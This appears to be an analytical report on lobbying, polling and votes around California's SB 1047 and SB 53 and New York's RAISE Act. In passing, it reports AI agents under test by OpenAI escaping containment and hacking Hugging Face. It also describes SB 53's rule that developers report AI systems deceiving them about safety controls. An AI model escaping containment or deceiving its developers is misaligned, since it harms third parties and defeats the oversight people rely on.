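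Elon Musk unexpectedly endorsed the bill two days before the Assembly voted. According to The American Prospect, Hendrycks, who advised Musk's company xAI on safety, wrote in Time that the two had discussed the bill a few days earlier. Lobbying reports would not include a dollar value for this kind of personal contact.

### How the opposition grew

The Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis of the bill listed 41 supporters, including the three sponsors, and nine opponents. The supporters were a narrower group than their number suggests. Many were AI safety research groups, student societies or small start-ups, and only one, a council of iron workers, was a union. All nine opponents were business or trade associations with long experience in Sacramento, including TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce.

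By the end of August the balance had reversed. More than 150 organisations and individuals had come out against the bill, and opponents outnumbered supporters by more than 3 to 1 in a later Senate analysis, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Those figures imply roughly 50 supporters, so the number of listed supporters had barely grown since April, while the number of opponents had multiplied by more than 16.

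Venture capital explains much of the change. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, said investors had been able to activate a network of AI companies. Klein had previously worked for the Assembly privacy committee, so the safety side also had some experience in Sacramento. Y Combinator circulated a letter that more than 130 founders signed. The 3 to 1 ratio of opponents counts each small company the same as Google, so it mostly measures how well investors organised the companies they had funded. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive.

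Some of the campaign's claims were inaccurate. The founders' letter warned that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others might misuse their work. The bill then required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury means lying deliberately, and Wiener later removed the provision. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that developers would have to certify that their models could not cause harm. Lovely (2024) pointed out in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that the bill required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty. Lovely, a journalist sympathetic to the bill, also wrote the American Prospect article.

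The investors also hired lobbyists with close ties to Governor Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney to lobby him for a veto, according to a Fast Company report that Lovely cites. Newsom had attended Kinney's birthday dinner at the French Laundry restaurant in breach of the state's COVID rules. Y Combinator hired its first California lobbyist, who was also close to Newsom. Neither fee appears in these accounts, but both may have been small, given how little Andreessen Horowitz reported spending on California lobbying even a year later. A well-chosen lobbyist can have influence far out of proportion to the fee, so the spending ratios for 2024 could understate this advantage.

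On 15 August eight Democratic members of Congress from California sent Newsom a letter asking him to veto the bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren organised the letter, and the next two signatures were Anna Eshoo's and Ro Khanna's. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against the bill on 16 August, apparently the first time in her decades in Congress that she had opposed a state bill by a fellow Democrat.

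Lovely examined each of the three members' 20 largest sources of donations over their careers. AI companies and AI investors accounted for more than $2.7 million, and software companies in trade groups that opposed the bill accounted for another $1.5 million. This $4.2 million was nearly half of what the three had received from those top sources, and Google accounted for almost $1 million of it.

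These figures show long-standing ties between the companies and the representatives, but they don't show that donations bought the representatives' positions on SB 1047. They cover whole careers, mostly from before anyone had thought of the bill, and include gifts from the companies' employees, many of whom presumably live in these districts. Any representative of Silicon Valley would have similar donors. Lofgren also gave reasons unrelated to donors, mainly that the science of AI safety was too young to write into state law.

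In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Wiener said SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Two of the signers, Lofgren and Khanna, told Mission Local that they still did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna repeated that regulation should be federal. Politicians rarely admit mistakes, so this is weak evidence, but it fits sincere belief at least as well as obedience to donors. Most of the other signers declined to comment or didn't respond.

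The large AI companies took different positions on the bill. Google and Meta wrote letters opposing it, and OpenAI did the same in August, arguing that the federal government should handle national security risks. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was neutral but preferred a national law. Anthropic was also neutral, and offered to support the bill if Wiener dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and made the bill rely less on enforcement before any harm had happened.

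Wiener made many of the changes, but not all. Dropping the division also saved the state money during a severe budget deficit. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but did not fully endorse it. Throughout this period, Anthropic was also a member of TechNet, which was lobbying against the bill. Newsom could cite the AI company's letter if he wanted to sign, but supporters had accepted a weaker bill to get it.

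### The polls as paid evidence

Both sides also paid for polls, and the results varied enormously.

| Who was behind the poll | When in 2024 | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | May | 77% | Not given |
| AI Policy Institute | July | 59% | Not given |
| AI Policy Institute | Early August | 65% | Not given |
| California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 28% | 46% |
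| AI Policy Institute | Late August | 70% | Not given |
| Wording agreed between the two sides | After the Chamber's poll | 62% | 25% |

The last result comes from Astral Codex Ten and the others from the American Prospect. The Chamber's result and the AI Policy Institute's late August result differ by 42 points, though the two polls were only weeks apart. Californians can't have changed their minds that quickly. Most had probably heard little about the bill, so nearly everything they knew about it came from the wording of the question.

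The Chamber's pollster told more than 1,000 people that the bill would create a state agency to determine how companies could develop AI. The pollster also told them that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. The pollster did not mention catastrophic harm or the $100 million threshold, which excluded nearly all start-ups. A spokeswoman for the Chamber said the poll question used language from the bill. A Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill told Lovely that the question was "really badly biased" and that 46% opposition was surprisingly low after such a question.

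The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked about a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they had not taken proper precautions. The same strategist thought this poll much fairer, but its question leaned the other way, towards support. It described the law's benefits and left out the costs, and few people will say they oppose precautions against catastrophe. The institute's rising figures may reflect changes in its questions as much as changes in opinion.

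The jointly worded poll is the most useful, although Alexander, who reports it, supported the bill and does not name the opponents who helped to write the question. It found majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in favour, and its results are close to the institute's from July and early August. About three in five Californians probably liked the idea when someone explained it to them. That is solid support, but it is weak evidence of how many would have held a veto against the governor.

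Polling is one area where industry did not outdo the safety side, which had produced at least four polls to the Chamber's one. The Chamber got its headline result into Politico's California newsletter before publishing the full question. Once Lovely obtained the question, the poll became an embarrassment, and Wiener called it "over the top". A small group can afford a poll, so richer opponents gain little from their money here unless they can get people to believe the result.

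### The votes in the legislature

The Senate first passed SB 1047 on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, with seven senators not voting, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). Two Assembly committees then approved it by 8 to 0 and 9 to 1. The full Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day by 30 to 9. Some news reports gave the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, an early tally from before absent members added their votes.

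The May vote is poor evidence of the sponsors' skill. The investors' campaign had hardly begun, and Democrats, who dominate the legislature, had little reason to vote against a well-known colleague. The August votes were a harder test, because by then Google, Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Pelosi had all publicly opposed the bill. It still passed comfortably, with only two fewer Senate votes in favor than in May. The number of senators voting against it rose from one to nine, probably in large part because some who had not voted in May now did.

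SB 1047's passage is more impressive because the industry clearly could stop bills inside the legislature in 2024, as happened with two other technology bills. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal's bill to fine social media companies up to $1 million for harming children won unanimous votes until the Senate Appropriations Committee weakened it with amendments close to what Meta had recommended. Lowenthal then gave up on it for the year. Bauer-Kahan withdrew a bill on AI discrimination after the Senate had cut it back drastically.

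One plausible reason is that the sponsors had technical answers to technical complaints and were willing to compromise. Wiener's persistence also mattered. Someone working on the bill told Lovely that Wiener had lost many political relationships over it. But part of the explanation may be that Google was concentrating on the two news bills that summer.

Some legislators may also have found it easier to vote for the bill because they expected Newsom to veto it. Opponents saw a veto as their best remaining chance of stopping the bill. If members thought the governor would take the blame whatever he decided, the 48 Assembly votes overstate how many would have defied the industry had the decision been theirs alone. Supporters would have needed two-thirds of each house to override a veto, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. They had enough in the Senate but were six short in the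 Assembly.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September and gave three main reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. It would also have applied strict standards to even basic functions, whether or not a company used its model in a high-risk setting. Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do.

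Newsom also rejected two arguments that the bill's opponents often made. To those who saw no problem to solve, or thought California had no role in national security risks, he replied, "I disagree." He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. The congressional letter, OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce had all pressed for federal regulation instead. The *Floor Alert* (2024), which the Chamber's members sent to the Assembly days before its vote, repeated that argument. If the lobbying persuaded Newsom, it was not with the case for federal regulation, or at least he was not willing to repeat that case himself.

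Alexander thinks the stated reasons were a pretext. Opponents had worried that the bill would burden small developers, and supporters had promised that it wouldn't, so he concludes that nobody wanted a veto because the bill left small models alone. This is a strong argument against Newsom's first reason but a much weaker one against the second. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI start-up, had told Goldman in July that practical legislation should deal with "use cases", such as autonomous weapons or voice-cloning scams. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, preferred rules against specific abuses such as deepfake pornography. Newsom's record also fits the second reason. He signed 18 AI laws that September, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and most dealt with particular uses such as election material, health care and education.

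Supporters and critics of SB 1047 disagreed about at what point a law can prevent a catastrophe. Rules on how AI is used work for a hospital or an employer, because the state can find and fine them, but a terrorist who adapts a powerful model to help build a weapon will not comply with Californian law. Supporters therefore wanted the duty to fall on the company that trained the model. Critics replied that the company can't foresee everything that others will do with the model.

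That reply is strongest for open models, which anyone can download and change. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, wrote that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source developers. She was wrong, because the shutdown duty covered only copies that a developer controlled. But a developer would still have been responsible for later versions if whoever adapted them had spent less than $10 million doing so. Meta argued that companies would stop releasing open models for fear of this kind of liability. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face agreed with the bill's aim of accountability but noted that public bodies and groups of researchers also train large models. CalChamber (2024) publicised a statement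 in which other academics objected that forecasts of AI risk were "unscientific".

Newsom could have vetoed the bill because of these objections alone, without hearing from any donor. He could also have justified signing it, since other researchers of equal standing, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, supported it. Access to a politician is most likely to matter when the merits could justify either decision, as they could here.

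The supporters' account of that access centres on Ron Conway, a billionaire investor whom Alexander describes as one of Newsom's closest allies. When opponents of Newsom forced a recall election in 2021, Conway helped organise the technology industry against it and gave $200,000 to the campaign. Alexander says Conway "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047, and suggests that Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, had similar influence. Alexander's information comes largely from anonymous supporters of the bill, and he admits that he doesn't fully understand why Conway cared about it. None of this shows that Newsom would have signed the bill if Conway, Kinney and the others had kept quiet.

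Newsom also seems to have been reluctant from early on. At an AI symposium in May, months before the final votes, he warned legislators against overregulating and chasing "a shiny object". Adam Kovacevich, who leads the Chamber of Progress, later predicted a veto because Newsom saw the technology industry as a "crown jewel" of the state's economy. Democratic governors elsewhere were wary as well. That year Ned Lamont of Connecticut effectively killed a broad AI bill by threatening to veto it, and Jared Polis of Colorado signed one reluctantly. Governors have to worry about jobs, investment and tax revenue across their states, which gives technology companies influence even where they have no long-standing ties to the governor's office.

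Most likely, Newsom was already inclined to veto the bill and the opposition made it easier. Opposition from Pelosi and the eight members of Congress was particularly helpful because it let him reject a Democratic bill without seeming to side with Andreessen Horowitz against his own party. Donors' ties may have strengthened his inclination, but the evidence is too thin to say that they decided the outcome.

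If those ties did matter, the safety side could not have matched them by spending more in 2024. The Action Fund's lobbying fees that year were more than twice what Conway had given to fight the recall, and the fund still had plenty of cash at the end of the year. But it had no history with Newsom, whom Conway had helped during the recall, two years before the fund existed.

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state develop safeguards for AI. He named Fei-Fei Li first, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her AI start-up. Supporters of SB 1047 took this as a sign that the bill's opponents would now write the rules.

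## California's SB 53, signed in 2025

Those supporters were mostly wrong about the experts. Newsom's working group, led by Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, published its final report in June 2025. The report's recommendations mostly resembled the policies Newsom had vetoed, though it hardly discussed legal liability, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on the report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

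The two bills are the closest thing to a controlled comparison among state AI laws, but their content differed greatly. The sponsors probably won Newsom's signature mainly by asking for less, although their earlier work was a large part of why there was a bill to sign.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action | Secure AI Project, Encode, Economic Security California Action |
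| Main duty | Guard against critical harm and withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| New oversight board | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of a model's computing cost, then 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable | Endorsed the bill |
| Meta | Opposed the bill | Called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it |
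| Final Assembly vote | 48 to 16 | 59 to 7 |
| Final Senate vote | 30 to 9 | 29 to 8 |
| Governor | Vetoed | Signed |

For a newly trained model, 10% of the computing cost would have been at least $10 million, or ten times the maximum penalty under SB 53.

The votes in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) suggest that the legislature was not the main obstacle in either year. SB 53 got 11 more votes than SB 1047 in the Assembly, but one fewer in the Senate. It had enough votes in both houses to override a veto, which SB 1047 had lacked in the Assembly. Some members may have found it easier to vote for SB 53 because Newsom's staff had helped negotiate the final text.

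### From the governor's report to the July draft

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. Wiener introduced it in January 2025, and its February version mainly protected whistleblowers at AI companies, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May, before Wiener added the safety rules for developers, so the vote isn't evidence that the industry had accepted regulation.

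On 8 July, three weeks after the working group's final report, Wiener amended the bill to require safety protocols, reports on new models and reports of serious incidents. He and the sponsors could move this quickly partly because they had already spent most of 2024 arguing over the details of SB 1047, and the working group had released a draft report in March.

All three sponsors promoted the new text as both the governor's policy and the companies' own. Nathan Calvin, by then at Encode, said in its press release (Encode AI, 2025) that the bill built on the working group's insights and turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law. This was shrewd, because it would be awkward for Newsom to reject his own experts' advice or for companies to oppose practices they had already promised to follow.

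The best evidence of the sponsors' expertise is a letter from the Secure AI Project and its allies, which appears in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The groups matched each of four recommendations in the governor's report to a provision of the bill. They also traced one short paragraph, on a developer's reasons for releasing a model, to a sentence in the report about "safety cases", or arguments that a system is safe enough to use. This fits the theory of legislative subsidy well, since the sponsors supplied the detailed work that tied Wiener's bill to the report.

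The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups also cited the report, which had warned against rules based on a developer's size because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. The groups reminded legislators that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it ignored smaller models.

Critics of SB 53 had a point, but Newsom signed it anyway. Either he had never cared much about his objection to SB 1047's focus on the largest models, or it mattered less to him because SB 53's duties were much lighter.

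Some of the industry's work was less careful. The Chamber of Progress objected to a $100 million computing-cost threshold that was not in the July version of the bill.

As in 2024, the Assembly committee's staff worked out amendments that strengthened the bill. Wiener agreed to yearly independent audits from 2030 and fines of up to $10 million. He also agreed to require developers to disclose the levels of dangerous capability at which they would take action, and to lower the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

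One of the committee's amendments limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had used the same figure in a policy proposal published on 7 July. By the middle of that month, the bill combined the sponsors' work with ideas from the governor's experts, legislative staff and Anthropic, which the bill would regulate.

Encode also worked to protect the state's power to pass such a law. Congress had been considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Encode organised five open letters against it. Encode says the letters represented more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. The Senate dropped the ban shortly before Wiener's July amendments. Encode calls its role "instrumental", which is hard to check. Its work against the ban benefited SB 53 but does not appear in any account of lobbying in Sacramento.

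### What the sponsors gave up in September

The bill lost many of the committee's additions on 5 September, a week before the final votes. Adam Billen of Encode told the Assembly committee that the last changes came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Wiener gave the same account. Neither said who had asked for each change, but the Assembly committee's September analysis attributed the cuts to "opposition concerns".

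The trade groups' requests in July give a better idea of how much the opponents won.

| What the Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted | What the September text did |
|---|---|
| Stop the Attorney General from redefining which developers the law covers | Left changes to the legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Stop defining contractors as employees in the whistleblower protections | Removed contractors from the protections altogether |
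| Simplify the overlapping definitions of danger | Merged two of them |
| Exclude harm from information that is already public | Excluded it |
| Let companies use their existing model cards, which describe a new model and its testing | Allowed this |
| Punish false statements only if they are intentional | Exempted reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Base the rules on a model's risk, not the developer's size | Kept the fullest duties for large companies and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million |
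| Give companies 60 days to correct a violation | Did not |
| Allow more time to investigate incidents before reporting them | Kept the 15-day deadline |

The opponents got at least what they had asked for on five of these nine points and part of it on a sixth. On contractors they got more than they had asked for, because the trade groups' suggested wording would have kept contractors protected. The Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still kept their position of "oppose unless amended", but their representatives thanked Wiener for the changes.

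The sponsors' biggest loss was the audits. The working group had emphasised independent evaluation, and the committee's staff had argued in July that companies, like students, should not grade their own exams. Without audits, the state depends heavily on companies' own reports and on employees willing to speak up. Billen told the committee that the final changes brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations. That is hard to accept for the removal of the audits or for the higher revenue threshold, since the group's report had also cautioned against judging developers by their size.

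The Secure AI Project had particular reason to regret another change, which narrowed the requirement to report stolen model weights. Its co-founder, Thomas Woodside, warned that such theft could make catastrophes possible, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and someone who steals them can remove its safeguards. In July the bill required developers to report any theft of weights. The September version required a report only if the theft resulted in death or injury, by which time a warning would be much less useful.

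The best-known concession cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, but it also raised the maximum for minor violations. In the July version, the $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that had knowingly created a serious danger at least twice. The maximum was $1 million for the first such offence and $10,000 for a minor, accidental violation, such as publishing a report late. The September version replaced this scale with a single maximum of $1 million, with the fine to depend on the severity of the violation. This was a large gain for the worst repeat offenders, but the Chamber complained that a company might now pay $1 million for a paperwork error.

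The amendments also require smaller companies that train frontier models to publish basic information about those models, and large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The July version of the bill would have required large developers to publish those risk assessments.

OpenAI seems to have won part of what it wanted. In August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it signed the European Union's AI code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law lets the state accept compliance with a federal standard instead of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict, but it does not allow the European code as a substitute.

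### Who supported and opposed the bill

The sponsors' coalition grew over the summer, from 38 supporters in the committee's July analysis to 54 in its September analysis, counting Encode once rather than under each of its three names. More than half of the 16 additions were groups concerned with children, young people or social media, such as Mothers Against Media Addiction. The California Federation of Labor Unions and Anthropic also joined.

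Encode probably caused some of this growth. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes it as one of the main organisers of a letter to Newsom from more than 20 technology and youth safety groups. The signers argued that similar rules might have protected children from social media. Billen made the same comparison to the Assembly committee and mentioned that Encode had recently brought 20 high school and college students to Sacramento. The comparison with social media, like the actors' support for SB 1047, connected a bill about catastrophes to harms that more people had already seen.

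The letter, dated 24 September, came too late to have much effect. By then the bill's text was final, and Newsom's administration had already helped negotiate it. That same week, Newsom hinted in a conversation with former President Bill Clinton that he would sign.

Overall support was not much larger than in 2024, when SB 1047 had roughly 50 listed supporters by the end. The opposition changed far more, shrinking from more than 150 organisations and individuals to nine, all of them business or trade associations. Nine such groups had also opposed SB 1047 in April 2024, before the investors' campaign began, so the main difference in 2025 was that no comparable campaign followed.

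The largest AI companies stayed off the official list of opponents. When Assemblymember Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair, asked Wiener why they had not taken a position, he said he couldn't speak for them. But GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* counts Meta and OpenAI among the bill's most vocal opponents, and the companies made many of their complaints to Wiener's office in private, according to Transformer. Meta called the law a "positive step" only after Newsom had signed it, so the statement is weak evidence of what Meta wanted before then.

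Anthropic's support came earlier and was more useful. Its lobbyist spoke for the bill at the September hearing, and the company wrote a letter contrasting SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic added that the bill would hold its competitors to practices the company already followed. Newsom could now sign a safety bill with the public support of a leading California AI company, but Anthropic supported it partly because the bill had moved towards what the company was willing to accept.

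Omidyar Network, one of Encode's earlier funders, also sent a lobbyist to the hearing to support the bill. Philanthropic organisations often leave lobbying to the groups they fund, so it was unusual for a funder to take part this visibly.

The change of sponsor seems less important. The conflict-of-interest allegations against the Center for AI Safety's director did not apply to the Secure AI Project. That may have made the bill a little harder to attack, but nothing suggests that it changed Newsom's mind.

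### The rise in spending

Technology companies had meanwhile greatly increased their political spending in California, to about $39 million in 2025. Meta started a super PAC in August. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed another, Leading the Future. OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with ties to the Democratic Party, and it also subpoenaed Encode that year.

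GovTech says the industry poured millions into a "last-ditch counteroffensive" against SB 53. That probably exaggerates how much of the money was aimed at the bill. The industry's super PACs were meant to influence later elections, and GovTech gives no figure for lobbying on SB 53 itself.

The rise in spending did not stop the bill, and it is unclear whether the safety side had more money than in 2024. The Secure AI Project began 2025 with far less than the Action Fund had raised the year before, though it may have raised much more during the year.

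The argument that the industry's money affected the law's contents is stronger. The super PACs appeared in August and Wiener dropped the audits in early September, so legislators and the governor's staff had good reason to think about the next election while negotiating. But the trade groups had made most of the requests in the table above in July, before either super PAC existed, and had given detailed reasons for them. Wiener might have accepted many of those changes without any threat of election spending. The timing suggests that the super PACs may have influenced his decision to drop the audits, but nobody involved has publicly connected the two.

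### Whether the safety side gained influence or asked for less

The strongest argument that the safety side gained influence starts with the veto of SB 1047, because the sponsors' defeat led to the report that later gave SB 53 its authority. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, joined Cuéllar and Chayes in welcoming SB 53 in the Office of the Governor's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Economic Security California Action called the law the conclusion of "a multi-year campaign", which is fair if SB 1047 counts as part of the work on SB 53. SB 53 also looked moderate next to SB 1047.

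The law also lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, a power the state did not have when such promises were voluntary. Nor can the developer quietly abandon the framework when a competitor moves faster. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, claims a world first for the requirement that developers report certain cases of AI systems deceiving them about safety controls. That requirement survived the September negotiations, but only for deception that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

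Much of the evidence that the sponsors had asked for less also came from them and their allies. Wiener's office said SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms". In its letter, the Secure AI Project called the bill's demands "minimal" compared with what the companies were already doing. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments to test their models and set up safety protocols. According to Transformer, most frontier companies, though not Meta, had also signed the European code, which requires safety frameworks but not their full publication. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, put the chance that Newsom would sign SB 53 at about 75% and thought the bill could be worth passing.

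Economic Security California Action's main gain, CalCompute, was also modest. The group's director, Teri Olle, told the Assembly committee that Stanford had only 300 of the specialised chips needed to develop large models, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. CalCompute is meant to narrow that gap, but SB 53, like the final version of SB 1047, provides only for planning it. The state agency responsible estimated that the planning would cost $2.5 million, according to the final Senate floor analysis.

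The sponsors lost the audit requirement in about seven weeks, which is the strongest reason to think that asking for less was what mattered. If they had gained much influence over the governor or the companies, they should have been able to keep this provision, because Newsom's own experts had favoured independent checks, the committee had added the audits, and they would not have begun until 2030.

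It is still unclear whether Newsom would have signed a bill as modest as SB 53 in 2024, because his circumstances had also changed. He was a possible presidential candidate for 2028, polls suggested that most Democrats in California did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, and Congress had still not passed a national law. But Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, which supported the bill, told the Sacramento Bee that Newsom "needs money from the tech industry". Signing a bill that required little of the companies let him respond to voters' distrust and the lack of a national law without much risk to his funding from the industry.

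Some opponents worried more about what other states would do next than about what SB 53 required. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said its "biggest danger" was the precedent it set for states to lead on AI regulation, which could leave start-ups facing 50 different sets of rules. Wiener hoped the bill would influence other states, and told the Assembly committee that passing it would send "a very, very loud signal around the country". By then, New York's legislature had already passed a stronger bill, which was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision.

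## New York's RAISE Act, signed in weakened form in 2025

Journalists traced lobbying contracts and advertisements to the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act while Governor Hochul was deciding whether to sign it or seek changes. Spending on the act is therefore better documented than spending on either California bill, though the data cover opponents far better than supporters. The best-documented opponent spent a few hundred thousand dollars, a modest sum in Albany. Industry still got much of what it wanted, but the evidence that its money persuaded Hochul is fairly weak.

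The legislature passed the act on 12 June 2025. That version would have applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. It would have required them to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Unlike SB 53, it would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

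### Who drafted the bill

Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Democrat, needed less technical help than most legislators would. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked in the technology industry for almost a decade, including at the data company Palantir and at a start-up that used early versions of the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. In an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025), he said he wrote the bill's first draft in August 2024 and sent it to all the major AI developers. He revised it in December after their comments, collected another round of comments, published the bill in March 2025, and amended it in May and June.

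Bores had a reason to stress his own part, since he was by then running for Congress partly on his technical background. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also traces the bill to him and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who carried it in the Senate. Encode says it "formally sponsored" SB 53 and "helped pass" the New York law. The wording differs partly because New York has no formal role for outside sponsors, but if Encode had written the bill, it would probably have said so when listing its successes.

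Scott Wiener had sought organisations to work out the details of SB 1047. Bores could judge technical details himself, so the theory of legislative subsidy predicts that free drafting help would have been worth less to him. He also had SB 1047 to work from. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, reprinted from MIT Technology Review in early 2025, describes an unpublished draft that kept the California bill's safety plans and outside audits. Bores left out the oversight board, the public computing cluster and the requirement to be able to shut a model down. He said that some criticism of SB 1047 had been "in good faith" and that his office had made many changes because of it.

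Some of the expertise that donors had paid for in California therefore reached New York indirectly, at no extra cost to the donors. New York lobbying records would not show this contribution.

AI companies supplied expertise too, but the bill's backers made a concession in return. When Bores introduced the bill, he said AI developers needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The third-party review and the whistleblower protections were dropped before the legislature voted, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores's office explained that existing state labour law already covered most of the whistleblower protections. Dropping the audits was a real concession, because Bores said the industry had refused to accept them, according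 to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*.

The companies won that concession by commenting on drafts, before most of the advertising against the bill ran. Bores said that venture capital groups in California declined to suggest changes at that stage and later became some of the bill's loudest opponents.

### Support and opposition before the vote

Supporters were well organised while the bill was in the legislature. Legislators received 79 letters about it, and 73 were in favour, according to the San Francisco Public Press (2026). The supporting letters came from a range of senders, including AI safety groups, start-ups, venture capital firms and independent experts. By contrast, California's SB 1047 had ended with more than three listed opponents for every supporter. In *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, published by the privacy association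 IAPP, Encode's Adam Billen said the act would avoid a repeat of the failure to regulate social media. Encode also made this comparison in California.

The trade association NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, the coalition led by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, lobbied legislators without success, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Free-market groups also wrote to legislative leaders, objecting mainly to regulating a model before anyone had used it (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*).

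The American Innovators Network sent legislators a memo against the RAISE Act and two other AI bills, warning that teachers, students and domestic violence services could get into legal trouble. The RAISE Act was very unlikely to have that effect, because it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. The warnings may have applied better to the other two bills.

### What each side spent

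The network planned to spend "north of six figures" on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found from state disclosure records that, by early October 2025, the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for work in Albany and elsewhere in the state. One contract, with the firm J Strategies, covered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting members of the public through petitions and social media.

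The network had also spent more than $100,000 since the start of June on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads about the act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than six million times. Its Facebook ads cost between $57,000 and $70,000 and appeared about two million times. Some of them offered readers a form letter to send to Hochul. These totals count every showing, so one person may be counted many times.

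Together the contracts and advertisements come to at least $350,000, though they may overlap because the J Strategies contract covered social media work. Transformer gives a more cautious total of "at least $300,000". Neither figure includes the cost of the text messages that the network sent to New Yorkers shortly before Hochul's decision.

The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Databricks, ran a second, much smaller campaign. It spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements that began on 23 November and may have reached more than two million people, according to *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025). Field asked several universities in the alliance, including Cornell and New York University, whether they knew about the campaign, and none had commented by publication.

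Much less is known about the largest companies. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated their state lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). That doesn't establish how much either company spent on this bill, but neither can have spent much more than $1.8 million under its own name on all its state and city lobbying in 2025. The tenth-largest lobbying client in New York spent that amount, and no AI developer was in the top ten, according to City & State's *NY lobbyists raked in a record $384.8 million last year* (2026).

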